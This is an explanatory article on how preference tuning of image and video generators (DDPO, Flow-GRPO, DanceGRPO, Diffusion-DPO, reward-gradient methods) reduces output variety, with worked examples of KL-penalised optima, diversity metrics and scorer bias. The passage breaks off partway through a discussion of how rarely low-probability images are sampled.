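# Diversity loss in preference-tuned image and video generators

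## What is preference tuning, and what does variety mean for an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then apply preference tuning, which is further training meant to raise the ratings its pictures get from people, or from a second network that predicts what people like. After tuning, the pictures usually score better and often look better, but they also tend to resemble one another.

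The effect is easiest to see when a single prompt is run several times. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, to raise its PickScore, a common measure of predicted human preference. In one version of the training, the outputs settled into a single style, and runs that began from different random numbers produced nearly identical images. In *DiverseGRPO* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues report that pictures of people showed almost the same face from almost the same camera angle, run after run. A user who asks for four images to choose between therefore has little choice.

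The quality scores did not reveal the loss of variety. The average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.41, and a separate aesthetic score rose too. When the *Flow-GRPO* team repeated the training with a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model departs from the original, PickScore reached 23.31 and the pictures stayed varied. So a high score does not have to come with a collapse in variety. However, the evidence on variety in that experiment consists of example images, with no numerical measure of diversity, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

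### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn to remove noise. In flow matching, each training example blends a real image x₀ with a field of random noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, t and the caption, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. If a pixel is 0.2 in the image and 1.0 in the noise, it is 0.6 at t = 0.5, and the correct prediction for that pixel is 0.8.

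To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, gets a direction from the network, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. Classic diffusion models differ mainly in adding a little fresh noise along the way. At each step, their network predicts the centre of a bell curve and the program draws the next state from that curve (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*).

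A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers, which the network uses at every step. The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. In a standard flow sampler, everything after that noise is deterministic, so the same prompt and seed give the same picture, and any difference between two runs of one prompt comes from the seed.

Most of that difference arises early in denoising. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues let groups of samples share part of the denoising path before diverging, then measured how alike the finished images were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity. This fits *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey by Liu, He and Li, which describes early steps as fixing the global structure and late steps as refining detail.

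Guidance strengthens the hold of the prompt. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program moves beyond the first, away from the second:

v = v_without + w·(v_with − v_without)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction. Larger values push the picture toward whatever distinguishes the prompt and usually reduce variety. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) raised w from 2.0 to 7.5 in a proprietary generator. Its score for variety on plain prompts fell from 0.839 to 0.802, while its score for showing attributes on request rose from 0.261 to 0.315. The generator itself had not changed, so a comparison of a model before and after tuning has to hold guidance fixed.

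Other things also reduce the seed's effect on the image. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little variation across repeated runs of two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell]. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links this kind of sameness to distillation, the extra training that lets a model finish in a few steps. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes another cause, memorization, in which a model reproduces particular training images for some prompts whatever the seed. Near-identical pictures from a commercial product are therefore weak evidence about preference tuning. It is more useful to compare the tuned model with its base model, the same generator just before the tuning began.

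### Where preference tuning comes in

Pretraining on captioned images first teaches the network what things look like and what words refer to. Supervised fine-tuning often follows, using the same kind of training on a smaller, selected set of images. One generator in the *DIMCIM* comparison was pretrained on roughly five billion images, then trained further at higher resolution and fine-tuned on aesthetic images. Preference tuning comes after this and uses judgments of generated images. It can use pairs of preferred and rejected images directly, or it can train the generator to produce images that a scorer rates higher.

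The last two stages overlap. Fine-tuning on pictures selected for their looks moves the model toward a particular taste, so a base model measured after that point has already lost some variety.

Even before preference tuning, a base model's outputs largely reflect its training data rather than a neutral picture of the world. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of their generator on a known dataset, compared the attributes in its outputs with those in the training images, and found a correlation of 0.85. For example, bowls in the training images were more often ceramic than wooden, and so were the bowls the model produced. There were exceptions, such as birds in flight, which were fairly common in the data but rarely appeared unless a prompt mentioned flying.

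### How scorers are built

A scorer, or reward model, takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns one number. Many scorers start from CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that a picture and a fitting caption have similar embeddings.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a simple linear formula. It multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. It does not use the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a horse gets the same score whether the user asked for a horse or a bicycle.

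The other common scorers learn from human comparisons. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how those comparisons were collected. For PickScore, anonymous users of a web app typed their own prompts and chose the image they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated several images per prompt on text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them overall. The second version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) learns from rankings of images from ten generators, made by people instructed to put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt. The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) uses separate judgments of aesthetics, prompt match and detail, plus an overall judgment.

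The usual way to turn such choices into a number is to assume that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two images with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an image that scores 1 point higher than another has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scorer to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. HPS-v2.1, for example, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on preference data, and its score comes from the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's.

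All of these scorers rate one image at a time, so four copies of an excellent image get the same average score as four completely different images that are equally excellent.

### Default, requested and demographic variety

"Variety" covers several properties, and a model can lose one but keep another. Default variety is how much the images differ when someone runs the same prompt many times with different seeds. Requested variety is the range of styles, faces and layouts that a model produces when prompts ask for them. For example, a model that produces a wooden table every time for the prompt "a table in a living room" lacks default variety. If it also produces a wooden table for "a glass table in a living room", it lacks requested variety too.

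*DIMCIM* measures the two separately. It uses plain prompts about 30 everyday kinds of object, and prompts that add one attribute each, such as a colour or a material. A question-answering model then estimates how strongly each attribute appears in each image. An attribute's score is its own average minus the average of the competing attributes. If wood averages 0.9, metal 0.2 and glass 0.1 for the plain table prompt, wood scores 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, metal −0.3 and glass −0.45. The measure of default variety is 1 minus the mean absolute score, which here gives 0.5; a perfectly even spread would give 1. The measure of requested variety is how much more strongly an attribute appears than the competing ones in images from prompts that name it.

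Across four generators of increasing size, the default measure fell from 0.815 to 0.785. The requested measure rose from 0.299 to 0.374 in the third model, then fell to 0.326 in the largest. Teotia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the two, but the trade-off is loose, and the models differ in data and design as well as size. The study does not isolate preference tuning, but it does show that a model's variety by default does not determine its variety on request. One model drew refrigerators in few colours by default and in many on request. Another drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, and did poorly when the prompt specified them.

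Tuning can also affect some kinds of requested variety more than others. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that call for specific faces, art styles, layouts or photographic tones, and ran it on the generator FLUX.1-dev before and after several kinds of tuning. After tuning with SRPO, the score for tonal variety fell from 0.408 to 0.352, while the scores for faces, styles and layouts all improved slightly. Two other methods did worse. They produced near-identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual look for prompts that said "low key" (dark, heavily shadowed) or "black and white".

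Demographic variety is variety in the perceived race, gender and age of the people in the pictures. Like other kinds of variety, it has a default and a requested side, but it needs separate treatment because general measures of visual difference can miss it. Twelve pictures of doctors in different hospitals and different light may be far apart as images and still all show white men. There is also no obvious target to measure against. An even split between wooden, metal and glass tables is uncontroversial, but for doctors one has to choose between an even split, the makeup of the population and the current makeup of the profession. *DIMCIM* excludes people for this reason. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the starting noise to raise ImageReward or HPS scores, using prompts that did not mention race. A classifier then labelled more than 80% of the images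 that had begun with Black subjects as White. The generators' weights stayed frozen, so this is evidence about how the scorers push images, not yet about tuned models.

### Measuring the spread

The most common measure of default variety is average pairwise distance. Generate several images from one prompt, compute a distance for every pair, and take the mean. Four images make six pairs. With invented distances, where 0 means identical:

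| Four images from one prompt | Distances of the six pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four clearly different pictures | 0.6 for all six | 0.60 |
| Three near-copies and one outlier | 0.1 for three, 0.6 for three | 0.35 |
| Four mild variations on one picture | 0.35 for all six | 0.35 |

A fall from 0.60 to 0.35 is a real loss of variety, but the average can't be used to distinguish the second case from the third. The Vendi Score uses the same kind of pairwise comparison but behaves more like a count of distinct images. Four wholly dissimilar images score 4, and four copies of one image score 1.

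The measured variety depends on which distance is used. LPIPS compares the internal responses of an image-recognition network position by position, so it counts the same face shifted to the left as a change. Distances between CLIP embeddings depend more on subject and style and may barely change with such a shift. DreamSim aims to match human judgments of similarity. Kang and colleagues sensibly report both LPIPS and DreamSim distances, because a model might keep its compositions varied while its subjects converge. They also track a separate failure, in which high-scoring images lose recognizable content. This check matters because four unrecognizable images can be far apart by any of these measures, so a variety score means little without a quality score.

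Papers on tuning sometimes report FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, as well. It compares two whole collections of images, summarizing each by the average and the spread of its features in a recognition network. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula reduces to

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

FID against the base model measures drift, which can accompany a loss of variety, no change in variety, or a gain. Suppose the base model's images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tuned model with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets an FID of 0.25. It gets the same FID if its standard deviation instead grows to 1.5, or if its standard deviation stays at 1 and its mean moves to 0.5, which changes the look of the images without making them more uniform.

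Another problem is that FID normally pools images from many prompts, so a generator that always draws the same dog, the same bridge and the same doctor can still look diverse. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* distinguishes losing whole categories of a dataset from losing the differences between seeds for one prompt. Detecting the second kind of loss requires comparing images generated from the same prompt.

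## How do reward fine-tuning and DPO change a generator?

Preference tuning usually adjusts only the weights of the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged. After tuning, the same prompt and starting noise produce a different image. There are three main ways to compute the adjustment. Policy-gradient methods generate images, score them, and make the denoising steps behind the better ones more likely. Reward-gradient methods calculate how each weight affects the score and change the weights directly to raise it. DPO trains on pairs of images that someone has already compared, so it needs no scorer during training.

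### Denoising as a series of decisions

Making high-scoring images more probable would raise a generator's scores, but a diffusion model has no usable formula for the probability of a finished image, because countless denoising paths can end in the same picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. In their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), the network receives the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image.

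A single step does have an exact probability, given by the bell curve from which the program draws the next state. The update, averaged over the generated images, is

change in weights ∝ r · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt)

Here r is the reward, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the weights to make the step the program took more probable. Suppose the network predicts a centre of 0.50 for one pixel, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the program draws 0.56. The log-probability of that draw rises at a rate of (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.10² = 6 as the centre moves up. A positive reward therefore pulls the centre toward 0.56, and a negative one pushes it away. The same happens for every pixel at every step, so the random choices that led to a high-scoring image all become a little more likely.

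In each round, Black and colleagues generated 256 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps for each. From each image's score, they subtracted the running average for its prompt, then divided the result by the prompt's standard deviation. Without the subtraction, aesthetic scores between 1 and 10 would always be positive, so the update would reinforce the denoising steps that produced poor images too, though less than those that produced good ones.

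The better of two DDPO variants splits each batch of images into four parts and updates the weights after each part, to get more out of the batch. From the second update on, the images come from a slightly outdated model. The method corrects for this with the ratio of a step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and clips that ratio to within 0.0001 of 1. Once a step has become 0.01% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* that clipping removes the incentive to move far from the previous round's model. It does not keep the model close to the base model, so many small changes can add up to a large one. DDPO had no other mechanism for limiting this drift, and Black and colleagues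 chose by hand the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate.

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed nearly the same update at the same time but added a KL penalty as an anchor. The divergence between two models' finished images has no usable formula either, so they penalized the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, which is an upper bound on it. They also explained that supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring outputs imitates a fixed set of images the base model has already produced, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current model and can therefore reach images the base model would hardly ever make.

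Policy-gradient methods treat the scorer as a black box, so any number can serve as the reward. Black and colleagues trained a model to produce images with small JPEG files, which users can't reliably get by prompting. They also found that training on a narrow set of prompts can change a generator's look on other prompts. A model trained for aesthetics on the names of 45 common animals also scored higher on other animals and, to a lesser degree, on everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

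### Making a deterministic sampler random

DDPO relies on the fresh noise that classic diffusion models add during sampling. A standard flow-matching sampler adds none, so its steps have no random variation for the update to reinforce, and calculating the probability of a step takes a lot of compute.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues converted the deterministic sampler into a random one. With v for the network's prediction and h for the size of a step, an ordinary step is x_t − h·v. The random version is

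x_{t−h} = x_t − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ·√h·ε

The last term adds fresh noise ε, with σ setting its strength. The term before it removes some of the old noise, which is estimated from the network's output v as n = x_t + (1 − t)·v. The two terms balance, so at every noise level the random sampler produces the same distribution of pictures as the original sampler, apart from errors due to the finite step size.

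The pixel from the previous section has the value 0.6 at t = 0.5, with v = 0.8. With h = 0.1, the ordinary step takes it to exactly 0.52. Liu and colleagues set σ = 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)), which is 0.7 here. The estimate of the old noise is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so the correction is 0.1 × 0.49 × 1.0 = 0.049. Subtracting this from 0.52 gives 0.471, and the program draws the next value from a bell curve centred there, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Because the step is drawn at random, it has a probability that training can raise or lower.

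At 40 steps, images from the two samplers were visually indistinguishable. *Flow-GRPO* used only 10 steps for training, which blurred fine detail and shifted colours but made training more than four times as fast. The poor quality did little harm because the method relies only on which images are better than others. The amount of noise mattered more. With a noise multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.7, the samples differed too little and the reward rose slowly, while far too much noise ruined the images and training failed. After training, the model generates images with the ordinary 40-step sampler.

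### Comparing images within a group

The "GRPO" in *Flow-GRPO* stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that came from language models. For each prompt, the program generates a group of images and converts their scores into advantages:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group. *Flow-GRPO* uses 24 images per prompt, but four are enough to show the calculation. With invented scores whose mean is 22.5 and whose standard deviation is 0.36:

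| Image | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | −0.5 | −1.39 |
| 2 | 22.4 | −0.1 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 22.6 | +0.1 | +0.28 |
| 4 | 23.0 | +0.5 | +1.39 |

The update then uses the advantage in place of r. This makes the steps that produced images 3 and 4 more likely, and the steps that produced images 1 and 2 less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a group of images with nearly equal scores change the weights as much as a group with large differences. Scores of 22.45, 22.49, 22.51 and 22.55, for example, would give exactly the same advantages as the original scores. Gupta and colleagues leave out the division in their method, LOOP, and compare each image with the average of the others in its group. Image 4 then gets an advantage of 0.67 with the original scores and 0.067 with the closer ones.

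GRPO keeps DDPO's clipped ratio and normally adds a KL penalty. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes these as GRPO's two stabilizers. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty by default in *DanceGRPO* because they saw little difference in performance without it. That is a weak reason to drop it, because performance scores don't measure variety.

*DanceGRPO* applies the same group comparison to diffusion models, flow models and video generators. It reports that DDPO and DPOK became unstable when trained on more than about 100 prompts, although Black and colleagues had used up to 398. *DanceGRPO* used more than 10,000. It starts every sample in a group from the same noise, because different starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. The samples in a group therefore differ only because of the noise added during generation.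 When there are several scorers, *DanceGRPO* computes an advantage for each one and adds them, so that a scorer with a wider numerical range does not dominate.

GRPO can use any numerical reward, so it also works for goals that have little to do with taste. In one *Flow-GRPO* experiment, an object detector counted the items in each image. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the counting reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Training with such rewards for number, colour and position raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt specifies.

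One weakness is that every step on a path gets the same advantage, although early and late steps do different work. Much of the later work tries to assign credit more precisely. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers in this area and describe several approaches:

- DenseGRPO predicts the finished image from each intermediate state and credits a step with the resulting change in score. It reached a PickScore of 23.1, against 22.5 for the original method.
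- TreeGRPO splits a partly denoised picture into several continuations and compares their final scores, which made training 2.4 times as fast.
- G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step, so that any difference in score must come from there.

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion to a random sampler altogether. These variants are mainly designed to speed up training or raise scores, so they don't by themselves protect variety.

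### Passing gradients back through the scorer

Because most scorers are neural networks, reward-gradient methods can calculate how a generated image's score would change if any pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They carry this calculation backward through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, then adjust the weights to raise the score.

Fine-tuning with the scorer's gradient can work quickly because each image yields so much information. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, and the scorer supplies a slope for each, whereas a policy-gradient method gets one number for the whole image. For example, if a generator outputs a single value x and its score is −(x − 3)², the slope at x = 1 is 4, so one sample shows that x should rise and how steeply the score responds. A policy-gradient method would have to draw samples such as 0.8 and 1.2, compare their scores of −4.84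 and −3.24, and infer that larger values are better. A realistic image has far more directions to explore, which makes the comparison noisier.

Carrying the gradient back through 40 or 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store or recompute the intermediate results of each step. Fan and colleagues chose a policy gradient for DPOK partly for this reason, and warned that gradients through so many steps can also be numerically unstable.

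The best-known methods differ in how much of the sampling procedure they pass the gradient through. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AlignProp and DRaFT as passing it through the full procedure. Both also have versions that save computation by cutting the backward pass short; DRaFT, for example, can use only the last few steps. ReFL runs most of the denoising without tracking gradients, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and sends the gradient back through that jump alone. With these shortcuts, the score directly corrects only the late steps, but early steps can still change because the network uses the same weights throughout.

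All of these methods need a differentiable scorer, which rules out rewards such as file size or a count of detected objects. The reward objective also doesn't refer to the base model. ReFL limits drift from the base model by mixing in ordinary denoising training on captioned images. Without such a measure, keeping the model close to the base requires stopping early, restricting which weights can change, or adding a penalty. Staying close matters more here than with a slower method, because the gradient moves the model toward whatever raises the score, even where the scorer is wrong.

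### Learning from pairs without a scorer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a collection of prompts, each with a preferred image and a rejected one. Diffusion-DPO, the version for diffusion models, trains the generator on these image pairs without new ratings from a scorer.

The loss comes from the same trade-off between reward and KL penalty that DPOK and *Flow-GRPO* use. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal tuned model gives each image the probability

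p*(image) = p_base(image) · e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Liu and colleagues use this formula in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* to analyse the loss of variety, but it can also be solved for the reward:

r = β · log(p*(image) / p_base(image)) + β · log Z

Two images made for the same prompt share the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the preference formula from the previous section gives a loss with no scorer in it:

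L = −log S(β · [log(p(A) / p_base(A)) − log(p(B) / p_base(B))])

S(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). At the start of training, the generator and the base model are identical, so the bracket is 0, S is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the generator twice as likely to produce A and half as likely to produce B, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1, S rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

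The reference model in this loss is a frozen copy of the base model. The loss measures the generator's preference between the two images relative to this copy's, so a preference the base model already had does not lower the loss. With a smaller β, the generator must move further from the base model to reach the same loss. *Flow-GRPO* reports that very small values of β could make DPO training collapse.

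For images, the loss runs into the obstacle that led to DDPO, because p(A) would require adding up every denoising path that ends in A. Diffusion-DPO uses an approximation based on the ordinary training task. The program adds noise to A and B, asks the network to remove it, and measures the squared error E for each. A smaller error stands in for a higher probability:

L = −log S(−k · [(E(A) − E_base(A)) − (E(B) − E_base(B))])

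The constant k combines β with the number of steps and their weighting. Suppose the base model's error is 0.10 on both images. After some training it is 0.09 on A and 0.12 on B, so the bracket is −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03. With k = 50, S is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Errors of 0.11 and 0.14 would give the same loss, even though the model would be worse at both images than before training. The loss constrains only the difference between the errors, so lowering it does not guarantee that the preferred image becomes more likely.

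DPO also uses the reference model only on the images in the dataset, so the reference model does not directly control the generator's behavior on other images. Gupta and colleagues add that the coverage of the preference pairs limits what DPO can learn, whereas methods that generate new images can explore beyond it.

### What each method needs

| | Policy gradient | Reward gradient | Diffusion-DPO |
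|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Diffusion-DPO |
| Feedback | Any numerical score | A differentiable scorer | Fixed pairs |
| New images during training | Yes | Yes | No |
| What limits drift | Clipping between rounds; a KL penalty in some methods | Nothing in the reward itself; added penalties or early stopping | A frozen base model in the loss |

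The boundaries between these methods are not strict. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues used the *Flow-GRPO* scorer to build pairs for DPO from the best and worst images in each group. They also tried online DPO, updating the model that generated the images every 40 training steps. This did better than DPO on images from the fixed base model, but GRPO did better than both. *SkyReels-V2*, which describes a video generator, had also found online DPO better than offline DPO.

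Researchers at ByteDance and Kuaishou, which both build commercial generators, helped write *DanceGRPO* and *Flow-GRPO*. This is one of the few links here between a method and a generator's developers. However, the experiments tune models that were already public, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and HunyuanVideo, so they do not establish which method either company uses in its own products.

Xue and colleagues compared methods from all three families on Stable Diffusion, training separately for the HPS-v2.1 preference score and for the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt:

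| Method | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

DPO barely raised the reward scores, while ReFL scored nearly as well as DanceGRPO. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced DanceGRPO, and it reports the same scores that the methods were trained to raise. DPO's small gain could mean that the model stayed close to its base or that the method is weak. An experiment would have to compare the methods at the same score to show whether one reduces variety more than another.

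## Why does raising a score make images more alike?

Preference tuning makes high-scoring images more common. The probabilities of all images for a prompt add up to 1, so other images have to become rarer. How much variety the generator loses depends on how far apart the scores are and how close training keeps it to its base model. When the training uses a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the best compromise between scoring high and staying close to the base model.

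### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a generator draws one of several compositions for a prompt, and every image with the same composition gets the same score. Let b_i be the base model's share of composition i, p_i the tuned model's share and r_i the reward. Training then maximizes

Σ p_i·r_i − β·Σ p_i·log(p_i / b_i)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the shares match the base model's.

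At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one composition to another can't improve the total. Extra probability must therefore be worth the same everywhere, which means that r_i − β·(log(p_i / b_i) + 1) has the same value for every composition. Solving for p_i gives the formula behind DPO's loss:

p_i = b_i · e^(r_i/β) / Z

where Z again makes the shares add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this derivation in full. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its later appearances in control theory and reinforcement learning.

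Take three compositions with base shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Only differences in reward matter, so we can subtract 1.0 from each. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are e⁰, e¹ and e², or 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum gives the new shares:

| | Composition 1 | Composition 2 | Composition 3 | Average reward | Effective number |
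|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.070 | 2.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.076 | 2.87 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.135 | 2.73 |
| β = 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.199 | 1.06 |

The effective number is the number of equally common compositions that would give the same diversity as these shares. It equals the Vendi Score if images with the same composition are identical and images with different compositions have nothing in common.

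With β = 0.1, a different composition has become the most common, but the outputs are almost as varied as before. With β = 0.02, nearly every image has the third composition. A model that produced only that composition would raise the average reward by 0.13, and its KL divergence from the base model would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61. The penalty, which is β times this divergence, would be 0.16 at β = 0.1, more than the gain in reward, but only 0.03 at β = 0.02.

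The ratio between two shares shows why the change is so abrupt:

p_i / p_j = (b_i / b_j) · e^((r_i − r_j)/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. The effect of β, the weight on the KL penalty, therefore depends on the scorer's scale, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. GRPO also rescales the scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the scores in a group bunch together during training, this divisor shrinks, which weakens the penalty relative to the remaining differences. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the spread of rewards and the variety of samples did fall during GRPO training of image generators.

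In practice, images with the same composition get different scores, and the formula applies to each image separately. Suppose all images of one composition score 1.1, while another composition's images are split evenly between 1.0 and 1.2. The averages are equal, but with β = 0.02, tuning multiplies the second composition's frequency relative to the first by 74, and almost all of its remaining images are ones that scored 1.2. A few high-scoring images can therefore make a whole composition more common, and the images within it become more alike as well.

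### Is collapse inevitable?

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues argue that reward maximization inevitably collapses a generator to a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability on one image. Their proof lets β shrink to zero and assumes, as they acknowledge, that a single image has the highest reward.

A positive β rules out complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum then gives some probability to everything the base model can produce. That probability can be very small, though. In the example with β = 0.02, the first composition appears in about one image in 9,000, too rarely for a user to notice.

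Ties in reward matter more, because tied compositions keep the same shares relative to each other as in the base model. If compositions 2 and 3 both had a reward of 1.2, composition 1 would disappear as β approached zero, and the other two would end up at 0.6 and 0.4, the same 3:2 ratio as in the base model. If all three had equal rewards, their shares would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for any β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count equal rewards among the causes of collapse, because lowering β never makes a rare option more likely relative to a common one of the same quality. That is a fair criticism if the goal is even coverage. But when rewards are tied, the tuned model is no less varied than its base model, so the paper's title overstates the objective's effect.

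Exact ties are rare with a scorer such as PickScore, but a small enough gap has nearly the same effect. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 changes the ratio between two shares by only about 10%. Ties are common when the reward comes from counting objects. Every image with the requested four giraffes scores 1, whether it is a photograph or a watercolour, so at the optimum the correct images keep the base model's mix of styles. An aesthetic scorer gives the photograph and the watercolour different scores, so in theory training on it changes that mix much more.

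### How training can narrow outputs further

Training with a KL penalty should end at the optimum. Training without the penalty, the default in *DanceGRPO*, has no such endpoint, so the result depends on the path training takes and on when the developers stop it.

In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues describe that path with the replicator equation, which also describes competing types in evolutionary biology. They divide a prompt's possible images into modes, such as different compositions or styles of lighting. If w_k is the share of mode k, r_k its average reward and r̄ the average over all images, then

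dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − r̄)

In the three-composition example, r̄ starts at 1.07, so the first composition shrinks at a rate of 7% per unit of time, while the second grows at 3% and the third at 13%. As the third becomes more common, r̄ rises past 1.1, and the second composition starts to shrink too, although its score has not changed.

The solution is w_k(t) = w_k(0)·e^(r_k·t), divided by the total. This is the KL formula with t in place of 1/β, so in this idealized picture, stopping training at t gives the same shares as a KL penalty with β = 1/t. At t = 10 the shares are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and at t = 50 the third composition has a share of 0.99. Modes with equal rewards keep their relative shares, as before.

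However, *DiverseGRPO* states the equation without deriving it for a neural network, where all modes depend on the same weights. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple model that has one adjustable number for each outcome. They obtain

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Here, an outcome's current probability affects how fast it gains on the others. Suppose the base shares had been 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, with the same rewards as before. The average reward would be 1.055, so p·a would be 0.020 for composition 2 and 0.007 for composition 3. Composition 2 would pull further ahead for a while, even though composition 3 scores higher.

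Sinha and colleagues claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this when all rewards are equal, because every a is then zero and nothing changes. It does show that when two equally good outcomes compete with a worse one, the more common of the two extends its lead over the other, though more and more slowly as the worse outcome disappears.

Random sampling adds to this drift. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) considers several equally good options and one bad one. It proves that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, both GRPO and the simplest policy-gradient method end up always choosing the same good option. With the penalty, if the simpler method settles, the good options keep their original proportions. So a KL penalty can preserve variety even when it doesn't change which images count as good.

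In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) observed the process in a small artificial model. Three of its possible outputs were correct, and they trained it using GRPO without a KL penalty. Nearly all the probability went to the correct output that had been most likely at the start. When the outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the samples determined which correct output became dominant.

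These results concern toy problems and language models. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) comes closer to image generation because it uses diffusion models, though they produce actions instead of images. In a toy task with symmetric rewards, a tight limit on distance from the pretrained model preserved several solutions, but a looser limit led to a single one even though the rewards were equal.

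Rare images face a further difficulty, because a policy-gradient method learns only from the images it generates. If a composition has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of K images is

1 − (1 − p)^K

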